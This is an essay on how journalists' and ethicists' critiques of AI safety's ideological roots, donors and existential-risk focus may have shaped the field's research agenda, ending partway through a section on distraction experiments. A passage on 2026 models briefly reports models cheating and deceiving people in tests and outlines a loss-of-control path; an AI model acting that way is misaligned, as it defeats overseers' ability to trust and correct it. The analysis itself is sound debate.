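# How outside critiques of AI safety's ideological roots have changed its research agenda

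## AI safety, its origins and its outside critics

AI safety is the research field and movement that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Its members have historically worried most about advanced AI that people could no longer control. Much of the field grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the rationalist community, three overlapping communities centred in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Journalists, ethicists and AI ethics researchers have criticised the field for that ideology, for its donors, and for dwelling on speculative disasters while AI already harms people. Their criticism may have changed what safety organisations study, how they present themselves and how policymakers receive them. It may also have had little effect, with the changes caused instead by better models, a financial scandal and elections.

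### Two fields with a disputed border

"AI safety" has no settled definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad one, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on biased hiring software or leaked private data would therefore count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet talk and act as if safety meant catastrophe from future systems. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* described the same narrow usage in March 2024, when a committee that advises the White House was discussing how far to broaden the term. This ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether a research agenda has changed, because an organisation that starts classifying its old fairness work as "safety" may be doing the same research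 as before.

AI ethics is the research field that studies bias, accountability, labour, privacy and power in AI systems already in use. Its main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, and much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts. They describe the quarrel between the fields as a struggle over scarce attention, preparedness and funding. That description fits the critics' best-known complaint, the distraction argument, which is that focusing on existential risk draws attention, money or political will away from harms AI already causes.

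Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) uses almost the same wording. A lasting global tyranny that killed nobody could qualify under the second half of the definition.

People often sort the two fields into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these labels combine four separate distinctions: how advanced the AI is, and how distant, certain and extreme its effects are. Research on whether today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations fits neither label, because it concerns current systems but distant effects. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, treat the two camps as stereotypes, and note that the actual groups overlap,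 disagree internally and support many of the same policy proposals.

### Where the ideas, the staff and the money came from

These movements added organisation to a fear that is older than any of them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned of "the dominance of the machine".

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, recounts this history. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. By 2005 its staff had come to think such a system might kill everyone, and they turned to preventing that. The rationalist community, whose members developed many of the early arguments about dangerous AI,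 grew around Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had spent more than a decade on mailing lists with people from MIRI before he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Two claims from this circle shaped the field: that giving an AGI human values is an extremely hard technical problem, and that AI progress may at some point accelerate sharply. Critics noticed that only a minority of the people at the two institutes had a background in technical AI research.

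Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Its early organisations were Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers; Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) dates them to 2009 and 2011. Many effective altruists came to accept longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. This view readily leads to concern about AI. If the future could hold a hundred trillion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a hundred million lives in expectation, more than almost any charity could hope to save, and to someone who has read Bostrom, AI looks like one of the likelier causes of extinction.

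The movement also supplied the field with people. In 2020 Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025), the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety, surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reported that the strongest influences on them were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, Bostrom's institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. In 2023 the funder ran another survey, of 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reported that, when asked an open-ended question about the top four influences on their careers, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% an EA conference and 11% Yudkowsky's writing.

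These numbers should be treated with caution. The funder chose whom to survey, partly through organisations that recruit for the field, and respondents knew who was asking. Bergal acknowledges that both may have skewed the answers, and adds that the 2023 survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Rose's respondents were largely success stories. The surveys establish that EA was a main route into AI safety, but they don't show what share of the whole field took it, and they are even less informative about the share that takes it now.

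AI safety also began to attract large donations. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute in 2015. Open Philanthropy began its programme on AI risk the next year and had granted $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. Companies received money too, including $30 million for OpenAI. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest based on public information and best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at $400 million, over two-thirds of all the funding it lists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a figure of $205 million since January 2024, apparently because it counts one grant programme where the bulletin counts two. On either count, one donor's preferences have a large influence on the field. That influence extends to careers advice, since 80,000 Hours discloses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that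 Coefficient is its primary funder.

Funding is becoming slightly less concentrated. The bulletin estimates that Coefficient's share will fall to just over half in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation is expected to give $250 million. Governments also contribute. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project fund in July 2025 with over £15 million from public bodies, companies and foundations, and new partners have since raised it to £27 million.

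*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that ideas, recruitment and funding reinforce one another so closely that the people involved form a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. If this is right, outside critics have a harder job, because they have to persuade people who met through the same student groups, post on the same forums and apply to the same funder.

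### Who counts as an outside critic

An outside critic here means someone who attacks AI safety's ideology, funding or priorities without belonging to the movement. Most are journalists, ethicists or AI-ethics researchers, and the best known is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), Gebru charged that effective altruism's ideology was "driving the research agenda" in AI and creating a race to build harmful systems. Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science*, argues instead that the field's technical agenda is inadequate. It calls for sociotechnical research, which studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and settings in which it is used. The response to this request is easier to check than the response to Gebru's criticism, because one can look for the research.

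Critics inside the movement often want similar things to those outside it. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calling the field's enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) "misguided". It also cites a 2023 LessWrong post in which the AI professor David Krueger reported that one reason safety researchers outside universities avoid mainstream venues is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. When a safety organisation changes course, an outsider's article may get the credit for a change that a colleague's complaint brought about. Some critics belong partly to both groups. Transformer, for example, is a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

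Politicians belong in a third group because they can withhold contracts, demand documents and pass laws. An organisation may give way to a senator because it fears these powers, even if it finds the senator's argument unconvincing.

### Timeline

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy starts its grant programme on AI risk.
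- 2018: The AI-ethics conferences AIES and FAccT begin.
- February 2020: Prunkl and Whittlestone describe hostility between the "near-term" and "long-term" camps, including the complaint that long-term worries are a distraction.
- December 2020: Gebru leaves Google after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models.
- November 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a large new source of EA money, collapses.
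- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- December 2022: *WIRED* publishes Gebru's article on effective altruism.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and AI-ethics researchers object that the letter neglects present harms.
- May 2023: Heads of the leading AI companies sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
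- July 2023: *Science* publishes Lazar and Nelson's call for a sociotechnical approach.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, where Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes.
- April 2024: Gebru and Émile Torres publish the paper on "TESCREAL", their acronym for seven ideologies that, in the words of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, have roots in the "Anglo-American eugenics tradition".
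- January 2025: A new administration takes office in the United States.
- July 2025: UK AISI launches the Alignment Project.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving, a change Coefficient Giving (2025) attributes to its work with more donors.
- September 2026: US administration officials attack effective altruism.
- October 2026: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh revise their comparison of 3,555 safety and ethics papers.

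### How to tell whether a critique changed anything

A critique changed an agenda if four things are true:

1. The change came after the critique.
2. The change went in the direction the critique asked for.
3. The people who changed course acknowledged the critique.
4. Nothing else explains the change better.

The first condition is easy to meet. Critics were already calling long-term worries a distraction by 2020, so nearly everything safety organisations have done since came after some critique. Timing is informative only when a particular article is compared with a particular decision.

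Judging the direction in which a research agenda has moved takes more care than it seems to, and Prunkl and Whittlestone's four choices help. A team that stops theorising about superintelligence and starts testing whether a current chatbot can help build a bioweapon has moved towards present-day systems but kept its interest in extreme harm. That change gives nothing to a critic who wanted research on discrimination.

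The most direct evidence that critics influenced an organisation is its own acknowledgement, but this can mislead. Organisations like to look responsive, so they may thank critics for a decision they had already made. They also dislike conceding a point to hostile journalists, so their silence doesn't rule out influence.

The fourth condition concerns what would have happened anyway. Critics' influence should be judged by this test, just as effective altruists judge their own grants. In Campos and Schiff's example, Alice receives a grant for research that ten other teams are also pursuing. The grant's true impact is only the difference between the research that was done and what would have been done without her, which might be close to nothing. Some in the movement defend Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI by saying that the company would have raised the money elsewhere.

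Four rival explanations come up again and again:

- ChatGPT and more capable models. Once millions of people use a system, its effects on them are there to study, and researchers need no critic to point them out. *Building the field of AI safety* credits some of the field's growth to this surge of interest and some to deliberate recruitment. A change with this cause should also turn up at organisations that nobody had criticised.
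- The collapse of FTX. It took away money and made association with EA embarrassing. That would explain a new name or a rewritten web page better than a new research programme.
- Commercial interest. Customers dislike offensive or unreliable products, so companies have their own reasons to fix some present harms. The same motive can cut the other way: Lazar and Nelson observed companies investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems.
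- Changes of government. Organisations that want official money or access adapt their language to whoever is in office. In 2024 one attendee at the White House advisers' meeting worried to Semafor that a broader definition of safety would make it sound like what conservatives call "woke AI".

The last two can also hide the critics' influence. If critics persuade a laboratory to study bias and a new government then makes the subject awkward, the work may disappear from view, and later observers will conclude that the critics failed.

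FTX filed for bankruptcy, ChatGPT came out and Gebru's article appeared within about five weeks in late 2022, which makes it especially hard to attribute a change in 2023 to any one of them.

An invented case shows how the test works. In March 2023 a magazine accuses a laboratory of ignoring how its models treat job applicants of different races. In March 2024 the laboratory opens a societal-impacts team. The change comes after the criticism and roughly matches what it called for. Many claims of influence rest on only this much evidence, which isn't enough to show that the criticism influenced the laboratory.

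A researcher might then find an email from April 2023 in which the laboratory's director circulates the article and asks for a proposal. If the team's first project also tests hiring tools, and its founder, who has since left and has nothing to gain, says the article started it, influence looks likely. It looks unlikely if instead the board approved the budget in January 2023, a large customer had demanded a bias audit, and the team's first paper is about people growing attached to chatbots, which the magazine never mentioned. In a middle case, the laboratory had already planned a team for 2025, and the article brought it forward by a year but perhaps changed nothing else.

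Comparison with other laboratories would also help. Suppose magazines criticized ten laboratories and six of them opened such teams, while five of ten similar laboratories that nobody criticized did the same. Five of the six teams would probably have been opened anyway, so the chance that criticism made the difference at any one of the six laboratories would be about one in six. If only one of the uncriticized laboratories had opened a team, the chance would be about five in six. These estimates assume that the two groups are otherwise alike, that criticism never discourages a laboratory from opening a team, and that the uncriticized laboratories ignored what magazines wrote about their competitors. The last assumption is hard to believe in an industry this small. There are also fewer than twenty comparable frontier laboratories, so most of the evidence has to come from dated documents and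 candid testimony.

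## The critics' arguments and the replies

The charges against AI safety's ideology, its donors and its speculative worries rest on different evidence and require different responses, though people often conflate them. Someone who thinks effective altruism is harmless could still think that one donor has too much power over the field. Finding new donors would not satisfy a critic who wants a laboratory to stop building AGI.

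### Ideology

Gebru and Torres made the fullest case against the ideology in their paper on TESCREAL, which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. Torres is a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. Besides rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the acronym covers transhumanism (the wish to enhance human beings radically through technology), extropianism (the first organised transhumanist movement), singularitarianism (the expectation that AI will soon improve itself far beyond human intelligence) and cosmism (the ambition to settle space and re-engineer the universe). Their argument has five premises:

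1. The seven ideologies overlap in membership and in their vision of the future, and they all go back to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed.
2. The prejudices of those eugenicists survive in today's communities, for example in a preoccupation with IQ.
3. People who hold these ideologies, or share their vision, founded and financed the companies that are racing to build AGI.
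4. Nobody can test a system for safety if it is meant to do everything, because nobody can say in advance what it should and shouldn't be used for.
5. By talking of "safety" and of benefiting humanity, the companies avoid answering for the harm they already do.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which they can test.

The claim about eugenics depends on a distinction between two waves. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the human stock over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. A second wave arose late in the twentieth century, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within a single lifetime. According to Globaia's outline of the paper, transhumanism connects the two, since the word dates from 1957 and the modern movement from the late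 1980s. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation from 2023, Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, and Gebru said she had been surprised by how direct the link was. Her example was Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote what she called the first book on AGI and wrote a cosmist manifesto. Torres pointed to Bostrom, who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

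The best-known reply is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan grants that the label is useful for naming assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Someone unfamiliar with these assumptions will struggle to follow the disagreement. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

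But people can share the premises of a debate without sharing an ideology, and Brennan's main complaint is that Torres infers the second from the first. Plenty of effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. The charge of guilt by association has some force here, because much of the evidence for a single bundle is evidence of contact, such as shared offices, conferences and donors. It shows that ideas could easily travel between the groups, but not who believes what. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works towards AGI subscribes to these worldviews. Bristow and colleagues therefore want critics to identify which parts of the safety agenda the ideology has influenced, which can't be settled by showing how the movements are related.

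Brennan mostly answers Torres's popular essays and doesn't address the claim about eugenics. The obvious reply to that claim is that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Galton also developed the statistics of correlation and regression, and people check a regression without considering his views on eugenics. Likewise, the origins of AI safety don't settle whether a very capable AI would resist being switched off. Bristow and colleagues make a related point when they separate the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. A person can reject the conception in which AGI fulfills humanity's destiny and still want AI to be safe.

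A claim's origins do matter when outsiders can't check it and have to rely on the judgement of whoever makes it, as with estimates of the probability of human extinction. If the people making these estimates come from one small circle that has long imagined the future as either paradise or apocalypse, outsiders have a reason to discount the numbers, though not to treat the probability as zero.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) use Gebru and Torres's history to explain what AI safety research leaves out. They argue that safety researchers' definition of catastrophe determines whose suffering counts, and that it excludes racism because of the field's intellectual roots. Their method improves on earlier versions of the critique because they stated beforehand which findings in the published literature would contradict them. However, a more ordinary explanation for the omission is that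 engineers who study misuse or loss of control usually measure models rather than people, whatever their movement's origins.

The premise about testing doesn't depend on this history. An engineer could reject the genealogy and still agree that nobody can certify an "everything system". One reply is that general-purpose computers have the same problem. Nobody tests a laptop for every use. People test for particular hazards and regulate particular uses, and evaluators now do much the same with language models when they check for help with weapons or hacking. Gebru and Torres could answer that passing such checks only shows that a model lacks the dangers someone thought to look for. That seems right, and many safety researchers would agree. The critics' demand also resembles Yudkowsky's. He wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Brennan notes that Torres has supported a moratorium that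 might be permanent.

The premise about "safety" language also has some support, because the word can mean different things. Tech Policy Press compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which safety includes protection from discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill in which it mostly meant preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other, which lets a company choose which sense to use. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru's example of evasion was OpenAI, which asked the US Congress for regulation and then said that it might have to leave the European Union when the EU regulated it. This is decent evidence that OpenAI prefers some rules to others, but weak evidence about ideology, since a company whose leaders had never heard of transhumanism might have done the same.

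Torres also objects that if the goal is a utopia for trillions of people and the end justifies the means, it's hard to say what would be off limits to believers. Torres gave this as one reason for leaving longtermism, after reading about utopian movements that turned violent. Brennan replies that repugnant thought experiments are routine in analytic philosophy, and that Torres has found little evidence of effective altruists acting on theirs. Many of them talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument once its conclusions become monstrous. Brennan admits that they can't explain in any principled way where they stop. This is a real weakness in the defence, because outsiders have to rely on effective altruists' good sense.

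By September 2026 Torres was writing less about ideological ancestry and more about conduct. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and recounts how William MacAskill, one of its founders, encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried to earn as much as possible to give it away. Bankman-Fried went on to found FTX and is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Torres also describes an $18.5 million country house that a leading effective altruist organisation bought for events. Brennan had already given the standard reply to the Bankman-Fried case, which is that effective altruists condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains some people who do evil. This reply understates the problem a little, because Bankman-Fried was following the movement's own career advice. But bad advice about careers in finance is almost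 no evidence about whether people can control advanced AI.

To meet the demand in the TESCREAL paper, a laboratory would have to drop AGI as its goal and build tools for defined tasks. A safety organisation could partly meet it by breaking with the ideologies or refusing to help AGI companies. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by other authors, cites the TESCREAL paper and makes a similar appeal in its title. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) shows an obstacle to such appeals in essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman presents AGI as the next in a series of historical ages, and Amodei presents it as a faster way to reach a future humanity was already heading towards. Anyone who accepts this picture will see little point in proposals to build something else.

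Brennan accuses Torres of wanting to end technological progress, and points out that through most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96% today. Some of Torres's essays give grounds for this accusation, since they call for halting innovation and economic growth. But it does not answer the TESCREAL paper, which argues only for a different kind of AI.

### Funding

Gebru's 2022 article had already linked the ideology to money. Critics note that the field depends on very few donors, above all Coefficient Giving, and that important donors have had stakes in AI companies. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, and his foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, which made it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Bankman-Fried put hundreds of millions of dollars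 into Anthropic. The critics argue that because researchers need grants, the field eventually adopts its donors' view of what counts as a risk.

Gebru told the Truthdig audience that a decade earlier, people in AI could laugh at talk of a superintelligent devil and get on with their work. By 2023, she said, the people who talked that way were behind so much of the funding that they had become impossible to avoid, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. She also suggested that the ideology appeals to billionaires because it never asks them to stop being billionaires or to put right what they do to their own workers. Musk, for example, could treat a racial discrimination case at his factory as a small matter compared with saving humanity.

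The argument about funding applies even if nobody is corrupt. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 young researchers already think extinction is the greatest risk from AI, and a donor who agrees with them funds 80 of them and 20 of the others. Then 80% of the funded researchers hold a view that only 10% of all the young researchers hold, though nobody has changed their mind or distorted a result. Pointing out that grantees are sincere is therefore a weak defence, and it would be better to show that the donor also funds work that could prove the donor wrong.

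A more suspicious version of the argument is that the warnings themselves serve the donors' interests. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of extinction could serve these interests by making a company's product sound powerful, attracting investors and recruits, encouraging rules that small competitors can't afford, and drawing attention away from copyright and surveillance. They add that well-meaning academics can help the companies this way unintentionally.

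All of this is plausible, but a warning that serves someone's interests can still be true. Such warnings also don't always serve AI companies, since a six-month pause would have hurt OpenAI considerably. Musk fits the critics' suspicions better, because he signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. Even so, we can't judge whether the pause was a good idea from his motives.

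Defenders of the donors say that a neglected subject has to get money from somebody. Ten years ago governments and universities showed little interest in controlling superhuman AI, so only people who already believed in the research were likely to pay for it. Torres's own recollections support this. Members of the longtermist movement once struggled to get Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, to take superintelligence seriously. Both later did, when they were already famous and neither needed a grant from effective altruists. Gebru attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and wonders whether scientists like to feel important. That may be so, but it would not mean that funding changed his mind.

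The reply that the field was neglected has also weakened over time. It justifies a donor starting a field, but it is a weak reason for the same donor to still be supplying most of the money ten years later, when governments, companies and the public all take an interest.

Critics have funders too. Silva did most of the work on *Whose Safety?* during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Torres asks readers for paid subscriptions to cover the bills, which might reward angry writing. If funding discredits safety researchers, it should discredit their critics too. This argument works against anyone who dismisses safety research merely because effective altruists paid for it, but it doesn't answer the complaint that safety funding is concentrated. A writer who offends a few dozen subscribers loses only their subscriptions, whereas a safety organisation that offends Coefficient Giving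 may have to close.

Brennan adds that every social movement raises money, courts officials and advises people on how to talk to journalists. That's fair, but few movements can afford to pay for fellows in Congress, as *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was doing for AI. Money doesn't explain the whole divide between the fields, either. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) accepts that financial interests contribute to it but calls a purely financial explanation simplistic.

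Critics of AI safety's funding want more donors, and less similar ones. They also want organisations to disclose who pays them and policymakers to hear from people outside the donors' circle. These changes are easy to look for. Gebru also wanted money to go to small local organisations that don't depend on large technology companies. A fall in Coefficient's share of total funding would meet the first demand on paper, but it would satisfy few critics if the OpenAI Foundation made up the difference.

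The September 2026 essay extends this critique to Anthropic's stock market flotation, which Torres predicts will bring effective altruism "billions and billions of dollars" because so many of the company's early people belong to the movement. Anthropic filed to go public the following month. How much money arrives will depend on how many shareholders give, and to what. If Torres is roughly right, though, the conflict of interest will be worse than anything critics described in 2023. Critics then worried that donors who had invested in AI companies were also funding safety research. In future, grants to people who assess Anthropic's models could rise and fall with the company's share price. Donors could reduce this problem by selling their shares before giving, and a few hundred newly rich employees might at least have more varied views about what to fund than a single foundation does.

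### Speculation and distraction

The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause on developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 28 March 2023. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. A few early signatures, including Chinese president Xi Jinping's, turned out to be fake, and the institute began to verify new ones.

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. The title refers to how a language model strings likely words together without understanding them. Gebru and her three co-authors rejected the letter. One of them, Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring harms happening now was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Three days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied jointly in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*,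 published by DAIR. The statement argues that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here, that people and companies cause them by deploying automated systems, and that regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The critics agreed with parts of the letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their support for watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media. They had proposed such watermarks in 2021. They objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

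*Nature* took the critics' side that June in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. They also argued that this image lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that the industry's open letters were setting limits on who counts as an expert.

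The distraction argument holds that attention and political will are limited, so whatever goes to the hypothetical danger of extinction comes at the expense of well-documented present harms. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Scientific American, list wrongful arrests, wage theft by algorithmic management, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. They complain that the case for extinction risk relies on pseudoscientific evidence. Other critics have objected to unsupported probabilities of doom and loose comparisons with nuclear weapons.

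*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) raised a different objection to the one-sentence statement on extinction that company heads signed that May. It argued that if the executives who signed believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. They did neither, so presumably they didn't believe it. This is a good argument against calling the danger imminent but a weaker one against calling it serious, because an executive might think that a rival would carry on, and a researcher might expect the danger in twenty years and want to start early.

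Price and Connelly (2023) answered the editorial in *Nature and the Machines*. Both had led the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so they had a stake in the debate. They found it absurd to suppose that people can't worry about two things at once. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*, Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argued that taking extinction seriously was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

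This reply shows that the two concerns are compatible, which few critics would deny. The distraction argument is about what happens in practice, when news coverage and committee time are limited. Attention to one danger might reduce the attention left for the other, or it might make people more interested in AI's dangers generally. Some researchers have measured which of these happens.

Price and Connelly also argue that the right level of caution depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Hospitals test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one patient with a failing heart is far worse than a wasted test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict fewer innocent ones. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The managers of the American space shuttle told an inquiry that they had aimed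 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the vehicle, while their engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. With eight billion lives at stake, even the managers' figure would mean an expected 80,000 deaths. Price and Connelly suggest the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. They think *Nature*'s editors had no grounds for believing the risk from AI was that low.

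The comparison with hospitals holds only if false alarms do little harm. *Nature*'s editors had argued that fear of an all-powerful machine might start the race that makes AI dangerous, and Price and Connelly never really answer this. Their argument about the burden of proof is stronger. An editorial can't establish that a risk is below 1 in 10 million, and if the risk is anywhere near 1 in 100, the critics' priorities are very hard to defend.

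Brennan thinks the dispute is simply about probabilities: people who expect AI to kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, other people worry about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Bristow and colleagues agree that the disagreement stems partly from how likely people consider uncontrollable AI, but they also find a difference in values. Safety researchers tend to add up harm across everybody, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two people could therefore agree on a 1% chance of extinction and still disagree about how much to spend on fixing biased welfare software. Bristow and colleagues' account seems closer to the truth. It also explains why people who might have accepted Hinton's forecast were offended when he said in 2023 that being replaced by digital intelligence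 was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

Defenders of AI safety also object that dividing researchers into two camps is a caricature. The Stochastic Parrots authors partly agreed with the letter, which is a small example of the overlap. Still, the research differs a good deal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find shared problems in the two literatures, but work on labour and the environment is much more prominent in ethics papers, and most research on the inner workings of models appears only in safety papers. The objection therefore does little to answer critics who want more research on labour.

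This critique therefore demands more research and regulation on discrimination, labour, surveillance and the use of people's data. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that companies should have to show where their training data came from and obtain consent first, and that existing agencies could enforce much of this. In 2026, Silva and Oduro extended the critique to the frameworks in which AI companies commit to safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but don't require safeguards when a model systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment. The two exceptions they found were NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

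### What the models of 2026 change

The critics of 2023 were judging GPT-4. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also find and exploit security flaws, and researchers have repeatedly caught models cheating and deceiving people in tests, so it is no longer reasonable to call these abilities imaginary.

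Some critics have hardly changed their position. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender says that companies use the term to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", and still puts immediate harms ahead of any threat to humanity. Bender may well be right about the term, but that doesn't show that the systems sold under it are weak. The old case against existential risk rested partly on doubts about what AI systems could do, and that part now looks wrong.

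The step from capable models to human extinction remains an inference. It requires that a model pursue a harmful aim outside a test, that people fail to stop it, and that the damage be permanent. Evidence of deception bears on the first condition and a little on the second, but has almost no bearing on the third. Critics can still fairly object when anyone quotes a precise probability of all three happening.

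More capable models also make it harder to set present harm against future harm. An AI-assisted hack of a hospital harms identifiable people now, using an ability that safety researchers have feared for years. Critics who want attention to go to actual harm have to include cases like this. Other present harms have not necessarily shrunk, however. A model can discriminate against more people when more employers use it to sort job applications, and progress in AI hacking is no reason to study this discrimination less.

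The history in the TESCREAL argument now matters less to the question of whether AI is dangerous, because people can examine dangerous abilities directly instead of trusting Bostrom's circle. Its premise that nobody can specify the tests for a general model in advance matters more, and Gebru and Torres were right about this if developers keep discovering what such a model can do after they have built it. This would be awkward for companies that treat the danger as a reason to build AGI first.

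Better evidence also reduces donors' power. In 2016, anyone who wanted to know whether superhuman AI was a serious concern had to consult a small literature, largely from one movement. A government institute can now test a model itself and publish the result. But somebody still has to choose the tests, and a field can measure a model's hacking ability very well while hardly anyone funds a study of how the same model affects people applying for housing.

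## Experiments and media data on whether existential risk distracts

Critics and defenders argued for years about whether existential risk distracts from AI's present harms before anyone tested it. It could distract senators but not newspaper readers, or the reverse, so the answer may depend on whom researchers study.

### What headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3).

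In each study, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*.

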